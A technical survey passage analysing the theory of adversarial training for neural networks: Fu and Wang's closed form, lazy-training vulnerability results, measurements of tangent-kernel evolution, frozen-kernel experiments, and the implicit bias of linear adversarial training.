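Convergence proofs for ordinary training don't carry over directly to adversarial training because the attack picks new inputs at every step, and the loss on them can jump when the parameters change slightly. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) handles this with online learning, where a learner faces a new loss function in each round. If each loss is convex in the parameters, gradient descent does almost as well on average as the best fixed choice of parameters. A very wide network is nearly linear in its parameters close to its starting point, so this guarantee nearly applies.

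The main theorem covers deep networks with the ReLU activation max(z, 0) and any attack. Training must keep each layer's weights within a distance R/√m of their starting values, where m is the width. At the best step of training, the loss under the attack is then at most τ above the lowest robust loss in that neighbourhood. For a network with H layers, the required width is of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, or the square of the input dimension if that is larger.

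Showing that the neighbourhood contains a robust fit takes a separate proof. Gao and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks if the tangent kernel can express a function that assigns the correct label to every point within the perturbation radius of each training example. In the case they worked out explicitly, the required width grows like 1/τ raised to a multiple of the input dimension, which is impractical for images with thousands of colour values.

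Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed this exponential dependence for two-layer ReLU networks. They assumed inputs of length 1 that lie at least δ apart, and a Euclidean attack of radius ε. With n training examples, the required width is polynomial in the input dimension and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), where γ = δ(δ − 2ε). For random inputs in high dimension, δ is about 1.22, so a radius of 0.05 gives an exponent 1/γ of about 0.7. If the two closest training inputs are 0.3 apart, the exponent at the same radius is about 17.

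The proof builds the robust fit explicitly, as

f*(x) = Σ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x),

where q is a polynomial close to 1 when x is near the training input xᵢ and close to 0 otherwise. This function stores each label in a bump around its training input and is roughly zero everywhere else. It works for any labels, including random ones. A network that learned it would resist attacks on its training set and be useless on new inputs. Adversarial training may well find a better function, but a proof of this kind can't guarantee it.

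Gao and colleagues also showed that robust fitting needs more capacity than ordinary fitting. They measured capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Fitting any n examples requires a VC dimension of at most order n log n, whereas fitting them robustly requires at least order n times the input dimension. They left robust generalisation open, but noted that extra capacity seemed to help it much less than it helped robust training.

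### The attack as a continuous flow

Fu and Wang wanted a formula for the course of training, so they replaced the discrete steps of both training and attack with continuous motion. An attack confined to a ball is awkward to describe this way, because the equations must account for the boundary. They therefore dropped the ball and controlled the attack through its speed. At training time t, the attack on the example (xᵢ, yᵢ) starts at xᵢ and climbs the loss gradient for a fixed duration S:

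dx/ds = αᵢ(t) ∇ₓL(f_t(x), yᵢ).

The rate αᵢ(t) can differ between examples and change during training. A higher rate gives a stronger attack.

For the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², the gradient is the residual f(x) − yᵢ times the slope ∇ₓf(x). As the attack moves x, the output therefore changes at the rate

df(x)/ds = αᵢ(t) ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² (f(x) − yᵢ).

The squared slope comes from a second kernel, ∇ₓf(x)·∇ₓf(x′), which Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularisation kernel. It has the same form as the tangent kernel, but its gradients are with respect to the input instead of the parameters.

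To solve the equation, they fixed the slope at its value for the untrained network at the clean input. Write kᵢ for the square of that slope, ‖∇ₓf₀(xᵢ)‖². The residual then grows exponentially during the attack, and at the end it is

f(xᵢ + δᵢ) − yᵢ = gᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with gᵢ = e^(αᵢkᵢS).

The attack multiplies each example's residual by a factor of at least 1. Suppose the label is 1, the clean output is 0.8 and the factor is 3. The residual goes from −0.2 to −0.6, so the output under attack is 0.4.

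### Training time becomes a matrix

Let r be the vector of clean residuals on the training set, and measure training time in units that absorb the step size. Ordinary training in the lazy regime follows dr/dt = −Θ(X, X) r. Adversarial training uses the enlarged residuals:

dr/dt = −Θ(X, X) G r,

where G is the diagonal matrix of the factors gᵢ. The attack thus acts as a speed-up for each example. An example with gᵢ = 3 influences training as if it appeared three times in the dataset.

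If the factors are constant, the residuals at time t are e^(−Θ(X,X)Gt) r(0). For factors that vary, Fu and Wang add them up over training into a diagonal matrix Ξ(t) with entries

Ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(αᵢ(u)kᵢS) du.

Their closed form for the output at any input x is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θ(X,X)Ξ(t))) (y − f₀(X)).

The formula for ordinary training is the same, with the single number t in place of the matrix Ξ(t). Since every factor is at least 1, every entry of Ξ(t) is at least t. The exponential is the only term that depends on the attack, and it vanishes as training continues, leaving the same limit as ordinary training, the minimum-norm interpolator of the clean training set. Fu and Wang call this AT (adversarial training) degeneration and consider it the main cause of robust overfitting. In their account, early stopping works because it preserves the effect of Ξ(t).

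The derivation has a gap when attack rates vary. Fu and Wang divide training into short intervals with constant rates and then merge the resulting product of matrix exponentials into the exponential of a sum. Merging is valid only if the matrices commute, as they do when G is constant. The limit of training doesn't depend on this step. The quantity rᵀΘ(X, X)⁻¹r falls at the rate 2rᵀGr, which is at least 2‖r‖², so the residuals go to zero however the rates change. The parameters also stay in the span of the training gradients, so the limit is still the minimum-norm interpolator.

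### An example with two training points

Suppose two training points have labels +1 and −1, and Θ(X, X) is the identity matrix, so correcting one point doesn't affect the other. A test point has kernel values of 0.6 and 0.5 with them. If the untrained network outputs zero, the prediction at the test point is

0.6 (1 − e^(−Ξ₁)) − 0.5 (1 − e^(−Ξ₂)).

Let the attack leave the first residual unchanged and triple the second, so that Ξ(t) = diag(t, 3t).

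| Training time t | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.039 | −0.152 |
| 1 | +0.063 | −0.096 |
| 2 | +0.086 | +0.020 |
| 5 | +0.099 | +0.096 |
| no limit | +0.100 | +0.100 |

At t = 1, adversarial training has fitted 95% of the second label but only 63% of the first, and it classifies the test point as negative. The prediction changes sign at about t = 1.8, once the first label is fitted more closely. By t = 5, the two methods give nearly the same prediction.

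In this example, the early adversarial prediction is right and the final one wrong if the test point's true label is −1, and the reverse holds if the label is +1. So although the closed form shows that attacks change the path of training, it doesn't prove that training passes through models more robust than the final one. Fu and Wang infer that it does because Ξ(t) is the only difference between the two formulas.

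If the attack had tripled both residuals, adversarial training would have made the same predictions as ordinary training, but three times sooner. The general case is close to this one in the infinite-width limit, because kᵢ then depends only on the length of the input for a fully connected network. If all inputs have the same length and the attack uses the same rate for each, every factor gᵢ is equal and adversarial training follows exactly the same path as ordinary training. Any robustness at an intermediate time would then come from stopping early, which works just as well without an attack. In this model, adversarial training can follow a different path only if its speed-ups differ between examples.

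### Attacks without a fixed radius

In the linearised model, the attack moves an example by a Euclidean distance of |rᵢ|(gᵢ − 1)/√kᵢ. This distance is proportional to the residual, so it shrinks to zero as the network fits the clean example. PGD, by contrast, can use the whole allowed radius however well the network fits the example.

An attacker with a fixed Euclidean radius ε would instead add a constant ε√kᵢ to the size of the residual, multiplying it by 1 + ε√kᵢ/|rᵢ|. If ε√kᵢ = 0.1, this factor is 1.1 at a residual of 1 and 11 at a residual of 0.01. Matching a fixed radius would require the attack rate to grow without limit as the residual approached zero, but Fu and Wang assume that the rate stays continuous at all times.

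With a fixed radius alone, training would still end at the minimum-norm interpolator. The training loss would be the sum of ½(|rᵢ| + ε√kᵢ)² over the examples. Since kᵢ is constant, training could lower this loss only by shrinking the residuals.

The frozen slope is therefore the more important premise. For an ordinary linear predictor, the attacker adds ε‖θ‖₂ to the error, and training can reduce this term by shrinking the weights. In Fu and Wang's linearised model, the attacker exploits the slope of the untrained network, which training cannot change. A real network can become flatter around its training examples, which is arguably the main way adversarial training makes it robust, but the linearised model rules this out.

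### The infinite-width limit

Fu and Wang first motivate the frozen slope informally by arguing that a wide network is nearly linear in its parameters, so it may also be nearly linear under small changes to its input. They then prove that a wide network trained on its real attacks approaches the linearised model. In the infinite-width limit, the tangent kernel and the squared slopes at the training examples stay at their initial values over any fixed period of training.

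However, the proof also sends the input dimension to infinity, before the hidden widths. The attack moves each input by a bounded Euclidean distance, while the length of a typical input grows like the square root of its dimension, so the perturbation vanishes relative to the input. The parameter gradients at the attacked input then match those at the clean input, so the linearised model can use clean inputs throughout.

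An attack of 8/255 in the maximum norm does not become weaker relative to the image as the number of colour values grows. If those values are around one half, the attack can move the image by about 6% of its length, whether it has 3,000 colour values or three million. Fu and Wang remark that their approximation also holds for large perturbations. In their limit, however, the length of these perturbations must stay bounded, so it still becomes negligible relative to the length of the input.

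The order of the time and width limits is a smaller problem. The proof of the approximation covers a fixed training period, but the return to the ordinary solution happens as time goes to infinity. One can choose a period long enough for the linearised model to come close to its end point, and then a width large enough for the approximation to hold over that period, so some very wide networks do come close to the ordinary solution. The argument doesn't show what a network of a given width does if training continues. The proof also assumes that the loss gradients added up over the training period stay bounded.

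The approximation requires smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU networks in Fu and Wang's own experiments. It allows any sufficiently smooth loss, but the closed form needs squared loss. Image classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the outputs further apart even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Training then doesn't converge to finite outputs, so the argument about multiplied residuals doesn't apply as it stands.

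### Strong attacks

Fu and Wang restrict their main conclusion to small perturbations. In an appendix, they argue that under strong attacks the network might converge to something other than the ordinary solution. They write Ξ(t) as the product of its largest eigenvalue, which grows without limit, and a bounded matrix. If some examples speed up far more than others, the bounded matrix can approach a matrix with zeros on its diagonal. They conclude that the exponential may not vanish.

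This exception shouldn't arise. Suppose Ξ(t) = diag(t, t²). Dividing by t² gives diag(1/t, 1), which approaches diag(0, 1), but both diagonal entries of Ξ(t) keep growing. The zero appears only because the argument takes the limit of the rescaled matrix before restoring the growing factor. With non-negative attack rates, every diagonal entry of Ξ(t) is at least t, so a positive definite tangent kernel makes the exponential go to zero for attacks of any strength.

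Within the model, the return to the ordinary solution is thus more general than Fu and Wang claim. So if real networks don't return to that solution, the strength of their training attacks can't be the reason, unless that strength makes one of the model's other premises fail.

### Adv-NTK and its tests

Fu and Wang used the closed form to develop Adv-NTK, an algorithm for training infinitely wide networks. It builds the infinite-width model from one part of the data, attacks the model with PGD on held-out images, and adjusts the diagonal entries of Ξ to lower the squared loss on the attacked images.

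For each experiment, Fu and Wang drew 12,000 training images from CIFAR-10. Adv-NTK used 10,000 to build the model and 2,000 to adjust it. They compared it with the infinite-width end point of ordinary training and with finite networks trained adversarially on all 12,000 images. The finite fully connected networks had 512 units per layer, and the finite convolutional networks had 256 channels per layer. Both kinds trained for 20,000 steps, or about 213 passes through the data. The table gives robust test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The finite networks were evaluated at their last checkpoint.

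| Network and depth | Radius | Finite network | Ordinary kernel | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 | 4/255 | 30.6 | 9.9 | 27.4 |
| Fully connected, 5 | 4/255 | 28.7 | 16.2 | 29.0 |
| Fully connected, 10 | 4/255 | 10.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| Fully connected, 3 | 8/255 | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 | 8/255 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Fully connected, 10 | 8/255 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
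| Convolutional, 3 | 4/255 | 18.3 | 5.0 | 29.3 |
| Convolutional, 5 | 4/255 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| Convolutional, 10 | 4/255 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 |
| Convolutional, 3 | 8/255 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 5 | 8/255 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |
| Convolutional, 10 | 8/255 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

Adv-NTK is more robust than the ordinary kernel in every row. Its advantage over the finite networks is less informative, because seven of the eight finite networks at depths 8 and 10 evidently failed to train. Their robust accuracy is exactly 10%, the chance level for ten classes. The eighth averaged 12.7% and varied widely between runs.

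At smaller depths, Adv-NTK matches or beats some of the final models but none of the best checkpoints. Fu and Wang plotted robust accuracy during training for the depth-5 networks, and most of the curves rise quickly and then decline slowly. Fu and Wang suggest that nonlinearity gives finite networks additional robustness that their theory doesn't capture.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the gap can be much larger. Finite convolutional networks of depths 3 to 5 reached 54% to 59% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, compared with 23% to 33% for Adv-NTK. Robust accuracy never declined in the depth-5 run, which Fu and Wang attribute to training too short for robust overfitting to appear. The fully connected networks on SVHN all failed to train.

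The Adv-NTK paper takes the method's success as evidence that Ξ(t) accounts for the robustness of adversarial training. The experiment shows only that some choice of Ξ gives a fairly robust kernel model, not that adversarial training arrives at such a choice. Adv-NTK tunes 100,000 numbers, one for each image and class, for robustness on held-out images, and nothing makes them resemble the matrix that attacks on the training set would produce.

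The settings also imply very early stopping. On CIFAR-10, Adv-NTK starts from zero and takes 50 steps of length 0.1, so the 100,000 numbers have a combined Euclidean length of at most 5 and a root mean square of at most 0.016. Directions in which the tangent kernel has small eigenvalues stay almost entirely unfitted. The baselines didn't include the obvious comparison, an ordinary kernel model stopped similarly early, so the improvement could come largely from fitting the data less closely and little from treating examples differently.

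### The predicted return to ordinary training

The table also allows a direct check of the theorem's prediction that long adversarial training ends at the ordinary kernel. The fully connected network of depth 3 finished with 26.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary kernel. For a ResNet-18, the figures were 15.1% and 4.1%, although the kernel version omitted the network's usual averaging layer because including it required too much computation. These networks lost some robustness late in training but remained far more robust than the predicted end point.

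The larger networks in the 2020 experiments kept even more of their robust accuracy. At the end of training, the main Wide ResNet of Rice and colleagues still resisted attacks of radius 8/255 on nearly half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way usually have almost no robust accuracy at that radius, so the network lost far less to robust overfitting than it would have lost by fully reverting to the behavior of such a classifier.

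One possible reason is that the networks were still far from the limit. Directions with small eigenvalues take a very long time to fit, and the experiments also used weight penalties and falling learning rates, which hold a network back from reaching the limit. If so, robust accuracy should keep falling towards the level of ordinary training if the run is long enough. The theorem gives no estimate of how long that would take for a real image classifier.

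Another possibility is that the kernel changes during training. Fu and Wang cite experiments in which a finite network's tangent kernel changed quickly during adversarial training and came to encode robust features. If so, a network that fits its training set completely would end near the changed kernel's interpolator, which can be much more robust than the original kernel's. Fitting the last residuals could still reduce robustness somewhat, as the theorem suggests, but the network would not return to the ordinary solution.

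### Later work on the end point

Even within its own model, Fu and Wang's theorem shows only where long training leads, not that the end point is fragile. For ordinary training, the missing step is the contrast that *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* proves between early-stopped networks and the interpolator. The setting is regression with noisy labels and a true function of smoothness s, where larger s means smoother. With n examples in d dimensions and a Euclidean attack of radius ε, the best achievable worst-case squared error is of order

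ε^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The first term reflects how much the true function can vary within the radius, and the second is the usual error from learning with limited data. Early stopping achieves this rate, but interpolation does not.

As in linear regression, good clean accuracy doesn't make an interpolator robust. The same paper examines a kernel with an added narrow spike, which lets a model fit the noise in small regions around the training inputs. The model's error on clean inputs goes to zero as the dataset grows, but its error under attack becomes infinite after a finite training time, because an attacker only has to move an input onto a spike.

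The 2026 paper's result on the interpolator and Fu and Wang's theorem would together give a complete argument if both held under the same assumptions, but they take different limits. The 2026 paper keeps the input dimension fixed while the number of examples grows, whereas Fu and Wang keep the training set fixed and let the input dimension go to infinity. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) proposes adversarial training of infinitely wide networks as a future tool for choosing architectures and training settings.

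## What the tangent kernel does in networks of finite width

In Fu and Wang's theorem, the tangent kernel stays at its starting value throughout adversarial training. This raises a theoretical doubt, because a model that keeps its starting kernel may be unable to become robust in the first place. Researchers can also check whether the kernel stays fixed in a real network by computing it after each epoch and measuring how much it has changed.

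### Why lazy networks stay vulnerable

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that two-layer networks in the lazy regime have adversarial examples very close to their inputs. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ max(wₛ·x, 0),

where each output weight aₛ is +1 or −1 at random and each hidden weight vector wₛ starts as a standard Gaussian vector. Inputs have d coordinates and Euclidean length 1. Training counts as lazy if no hidden weight vector ends up further than C₀/√m from its starting value, for some constant C₀.

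For any given input, one step of length order 1/√d along the gradient of the output changes the predicted class, with high probability over the random initialization. This result holds for all networks in the lazy neighbourhood at once, so it applies to any training method that stays in the neighbourhood, including adversarial training. As a corollary, every such network has a robust error of at least 90% for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere and a perturbation radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

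The proof compares the size of the network's output with its slope with respect to the input. The output starts at order 1 and stays there, because moving each of the m weight vectors by C₀/√m changes it by at most C₀. The slope starts at order √d, and lazy training barely reduces it, because only about √m of the m units switch on or off. In the proof, the slope stays above √d/4. With d = 10,000 it is at least 25, so a step of about 0.04 brings an output of 1 down to zero. The last part of the proof shows that the slope hardly changes along such a short step.

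Fu and Wang's linearised model has the same limitation, since training cannot change the slope that the attacker exploits. A network must gain robustness before it can lose it late in training, but the theorem applies to the best checkpoint as much as to the last one. The initial gain is therefore hard to explain with a model that stays lazy from the start.

It is less clear how strictly this applies to networks of ordinary size. The theorem requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times e^(d^0.24). For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the lower limit is about 8.8 million, while e^(d^0.24) is about 141. If the unstated constant were 1, no width would satisfy both conditions until d reached about 3 million. The distance to the adversarial example also grows with C₀. For C₀ = 10 and d = 784, the bounds in the proof guarantee an adversarial example only at a distance of more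 than 1.4, which is greater than the length of the input vector.

In experiments, much smaller perturbations were enough to reduce robust accuracy to zero. Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and after every update they moved any weight vector that had left the lazy neighbourhood back to its edge. With 1,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, robust accuracy fell to zero once the perturbation radius exceeded about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images. They then fixed the perturbation radius at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy quickly dropped to zero when this limit was below about 25/√m, but networks with a slightly higher limit resisted PGD completely.

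Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But a limit of 26/√m is still lazy by their definition, with C₀ = 26. At 1,000 units, it lets a weight vector of typical length 28 move by about 0.8, or 3%. So at a fixed input dimension, a larger constant can be enough for robustness without leaving the lazy regime. This also reduces the conflict with the convergence proof of Gao and colleagues, which assumes that a robust fit exists near the starting weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false, but Gao and colleagues let their distance constant R be as large as necessary, which requires a much wider network, and they claim robustness only on the training set.

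Fu and Wang's own kernel models are a further reason for caution. Adv-NTK reached up to 31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a starting kernel, so such a kernel can support some robustness at realistic sizes, though much less than a good adversarially trained network has.

### Attacks and features from the starting kernel

If a network follows its starting kernel, an attacker can work out its weaknesses before training begins. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derived such an attack from the closed form for ordinary training. For an input x with label c = ±1 and a maximum-norm radius ε, the best one-step attack on the infinitely wide network at time t is

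x − cε sign(∇ₓf_t(x)), with ∇ₓf_t(x) = ∇ₓΘ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X,X)t)) y.

The formula requires the architecture and the labelled training data, but no trained weights. Tsilivis and Kempe tested it on two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way with a small learning rate on handwritten digits and on the cars and aeroplanes of CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the kernel's loss gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the network's. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as those computed from the network itself, and both eventually reduced it to 0%.

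The kernel also offers an explanation of why robustness falls over time in these runs. Let vᵢ be the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X) and λᵢ the eigenvalues. The fully trained prediction is a sum of separate functions, one per eigenvector:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ Θ(x, X) vᵢ vᵢᵀ y.

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each function as a feature and test it as a classifier on its own. They measure its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images and its robustness by its accuracy under an FGSM attack. Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some had a recognisable meaning, such as the dominant colour of the image or its horizontal edges. Many features with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust, and looked like noise. The pattern was similar for fully connected and convolutional kernels.

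Training fits the directions with large eigenvalues first, so a lazy network learns its robust features early and its fragile ones later. Because of this order, a fixed-kernel model can lose robustness as training continues, even without an attack during training. This behavior agrees with the special case of Fu and Wang's formula in which the attack speeds up every example equally and all the benefit comes from stopping early.

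Stopping early can only preserve the robustness that the starting kernel's features provide, which isn't much. Tsilivis and Kempe built classifiers from only the most robust features. These classifiers were somewhat robust on cars and aeroplanes, but on all ten digits they could not reach useful accuracy without losing robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe concluded that features of ordinary models are probably not enough and that something like adversarial training is necessary.

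Attacks computed from the starting kernel also do not carry over to standard image classifiers. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) computed adversarial examples from the starting kernel of a ResNet-18 and tested them on the fully trained network. The examples caused no more errors than clean images did, whether training had been ordinary or adversarial. The close match that Tsilivis and Kempe found holds for wide, shallow networks trained slowly enough to stay lazy.

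### How far the kernel moves, and when

To measure kernel change, Loo and colleagues computed the tangent kernel on 500 training images after each epoch, averaged over the output classes. They compared two such matrices K₁ and K₂ by the distance

1 − Tr(K₁ᵀK₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖),

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the matrices agree up to scale.

In 100-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an attack radius of 4/255, the kernel changed rapidly at first and was close to its final state within about 30 epochs. Ordinary and adversarial training both followed this pattern but led to different kernels. When training switched from ordinary to adversarial at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, though far less than it had at the beginning. At 8/255, the adversarial kernel took longer to settle, and the runs showed robust overfitting.

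Tsilivis and Kempe found an even earlier slowdown in a six-layer convolutional network trained for 200 epochs at a constant learning rate and a perturbation radius of 8/255. The kernel turned further from its starting direction under adversarial training than under ordinary training, but it stopped turning after a few epochs. More of its weight also lay on the 20 largest eigenvalues, which is where ordinary kernels have their robust features.

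Both experiments leave out the part of training that matters most here. Loo and colleagues stopped at epoch 100, and Tsilivis and Kempe never lowered the learning rate. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed ResNet-18s for 200 epochs with the schedule that Rice and colleagues had used. They found three stages:

- For roughly the first 10 epochs, the kernel changes quickly.
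- From epoch 10 to epoch 100, it is almost static.
- After the learning rate drops at epoch 100, it changes sharply again and keeps changing until the end of training.

The third stage covers the same period as robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. So under the standard schedule, the kernel is not fixed during the phase Fu and Wang's theorem is meant to explain, even if one allows it to change freely at the beginning of training.

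However, kernel change alone doesn't cause robust overfitting. Li and colleagues also trained networks with TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting, and the kernel still changed after the learning-rate drop. Before the drop, all the training methods they compared had reached nearly the same kernel, which is hard to reconcile with the distinct kernels that Loo and colleagues found by epoch 100. After the drop, the kernels diverged. TE's kernel had a lower effective rank, meaning that fewer directions dominated it, while the kernels from PGD, FGSM and ordinary training had similar, higher ranks. Because TE was the only method compared that avoids robust overfitting, this is only a hint about which kind of kernel change causes it.

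Li and colleagues used the static stage to shorten training. If all methods reach the same kernel before the drop, attacks may be unnecessary until then, so the researchers trained on clean images first and switched to adversarial training later. An epoch took 25 seconds on clean images and 90 seconds with attacks. The table shows the results for TE on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

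| Clean epochs before the switch | Training time (s) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 | 81.9 | 55.2 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 81.2 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| 140 | 8,900 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 47.2 |
| 160 | 7,600 | 78.3 | 49.6 | 43.2 |

A network that saw no adversarial examples for the first 100 epochs lost only 1.5 points of robust accuracy against AutoAttack. Nearly all of the robustness can therefore come from training after the drop, when the kernel is changing. In these runs, the network doesn't learn robust features early and then merely fit a linear model on top of them.

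Li and colleagues proposed a remedy for catastrophic overfitting in single-step training but did not pursue the connection with robust overfitting. They say they did not investigate the general overfitting problem, and they do not explain why the kernel has three stages.

### Training with a frozen kernel

Loo and colleagues also tested how much robustness a kernel contains. They trained a ResNet-18 normally up to some epoch, froze its tangent kernel, and continued with the linear model that this kernel defines. In their "centered" version, they also subtracted the output the network had at that point:

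f(x) = (θ − θ_s)·∇f_s(x),

where θ_s and f_s are the parameters and the network at the moment of freezing. The new model starts from an output of zero, so everything it keeps from the earlier training is in the kernel. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 after 100 more epochs, with attacks of radius 4/255. Ordinary adversarial training without freezing reached 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy.

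| Frozen kernel | Further training on clean images: clean / robust | Further adversarial training: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.1 / 0.0 | 10.5 / 6.3 |
| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | 85.1 / 41.4 | 84.9 / 76.2 |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.7 / 55.5 | 81.2 / 57.5 |

With the untrained kernel, accuracy stayed near chance under adversarial training. With the adversarially trained kernel, a model then trained only on clean images reached 55.5% robust accuracy, more than the full network. Much of the effect of adversarial training therefore seems to be in the kernel.

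The results in the second row are harder to believe. The ordinarily trained network had no robust accuracy, yet its frozen kernel reached 41.4% when trained without adversarial examples and 76.2% with them. Loo and colleagues explain the 41.4% by arguing that a network's output accumulates contributions from all the kernels it has passed through, and that the fragile early ones do most of the fitting. They offer only speculative explanations for the 76.2% and acknowledge that PGD is unproven against frozen-kernel models. The 41.4% varied by almost ten points between runs, and an attack that sometimes fails could produce such a figure, so both results need checking with stronger attacks, including some that use no gradients.

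The same caution applies to two of their results on the late phase of training. Further training on clean images gave 62.1% robust accuracy with the adversarial kernel from epoch 10, but 55.5% with the kernel from epoch 100. The kernel apparently became less robust between those epochs, although it hardly seemed to change.

The other comparison started from the same epoch-10 kernel but let it change during the further training on clean images. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the kernel moved a distance of only 0.014, but robust accuracy ended at 45.0%, compared with 62.1% for the frozen kernel. Part of the gap may come from PGD being weaker against the frozen model. Still, a small kernel distance does not guarantee that robustness stays the same.

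The distance between two kernels compares their values at pairs of training images, but an attacker exploits ∇ₓΘ(x, X), the rate at which the kernel changes as a test image x moves. Two kernels can agree closely on the training images and still have very different slopes around a test image, so a small distance does not show that two networks are similarly robust. A large distance is not a reliable sign that networks will perform differently either, since Li and colleagues found that networks with different random initialisations ended with different kernels but similar accuracy.

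### Whether a settled kernel could explain the late phase

One could try to save the kernel account by starting it later. Suppose the kernel and the slopes at the training images stop changing at some time s. Fu and Wang's formula then applies from that point on, with f_s and Θ_s in place of their starting values, and with Ξ(t) counted from time s:

f_t(x) = f_s(x) + Θ_s(x, X) Θ_s(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θ_s(X,X)Ξ(t))) (y − f_s(X)).

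Long training would then end at the checkpoint f_s plus a correction from a kernel shaped by adversarial training. This would fit the observation that real networks lose some robustness late in training but keep most of it.

On CIFAR-10 with the standard schedule, the measurements of Li and colleagues count against this version, because the kernel starts changing again just when robustness starts to fall. This version is most likely to hold in runs that overfit at a constant learning rate, as the SVHN networks of Rice and colleagues did before any learning-rate drop. If the kernel settles in those runs as it did for Tsilivis and Kempe, a linear model could describe the whole decline in robustness.

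An experiment could decide between the two possibilities. It would start from the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy and continue adversarial training on the original schedule, both with the full network and with a linearised model that keeps the checkpoint's output but freezes its kernel. If the linearised model loses as much robustness as the full network, then fitting the remaining errors with a fixed kernel is enough to explain robust overfitting. If only the full network loses robustness, the late change in the kernel is responsible.

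Tsilivis and Kempe came close to this experiment when they linearised their CIFAR-10 network at the start of training, after 25 epochs and after 50, and then continued adversarial training. Training did not collapse, but it seemed to stagnate compared with the full network, and earlier linearisation left a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. But they kept the learning rate constant and did not use robust accuracy to choose when to linearise. A decisive experiment would linearise the network at its peak robust accuracy and use attacks that remain effective against the linearised model.

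## Linear classifiers for which fitting noisy labels does no harm

Fu and Wang's theorem does not establish how fragile the end point of long adversarial training is. For linear classifiers, theorists can describe this end point exactly, and Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that it can be close to optimal. Their classifier fits every training label under attack, including the wrong ones, and its robust error on new inputs still approaches the lowest possible value.

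### The end point of linear adversarial training

An attack of radius ε in the norm p lowers every margin of a linear classifier by ε‖θ‖_q, where q is the dual exponent, so the exponential loss under attack is

L(θ) = Σ exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ + ε‖θ‖_q).

Suppose some θ classifies every training example correctly even under attack. Doubling that θ doubles all the worst-case margins and lowers the loss further, so no finite weight vector minimises it. The weights grow for ever, and only their direction can settle. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent from zero, with small enough steps, converges in direction to the solution of

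max over ‖θ‖₂ = 1 of min over i of [ yᵢ θ·xᵢ − ε‖θ‖_q ].

This is the classifier with the largest adversarial margin. For a Euclidean attack, ‖θ‖_q equals 1 for every candidate, so the attack reduces every margin by the same ε, and the same classifier has the largest margin with or without the attack. Adversarial training therefore converges to the same direction as ordinary training, much as it does in Fu and Wang's model. But here that direction is a good one on the training set, because it keeps the nearest training point as far from the decision boundary as any linear classifier can. For attacks in other norms, the limit depends on the norm and the radius.

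Adversarial training can also converge to the limiting direction much faster than ordinary training. Let γ be the largest Euclidean margin a linear classifier can achieve on the training set, and let ε be the attack radius. Under an assumption about the training points nearest the boundary, the part of the weight vector θ perpendicular to the limiting direction stays bounded, while the length of θ grows at least like log t/(γ − ε) over t steps. A radius of 0.9γ makes that lower bound ten times as large as without an attack. If the radius moves closer to γ as the planned number of steps T increases, the error in direction falls roughly like 1/√T, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. For general norms, the proven rate is log n/log t, where n is the number of training examples.

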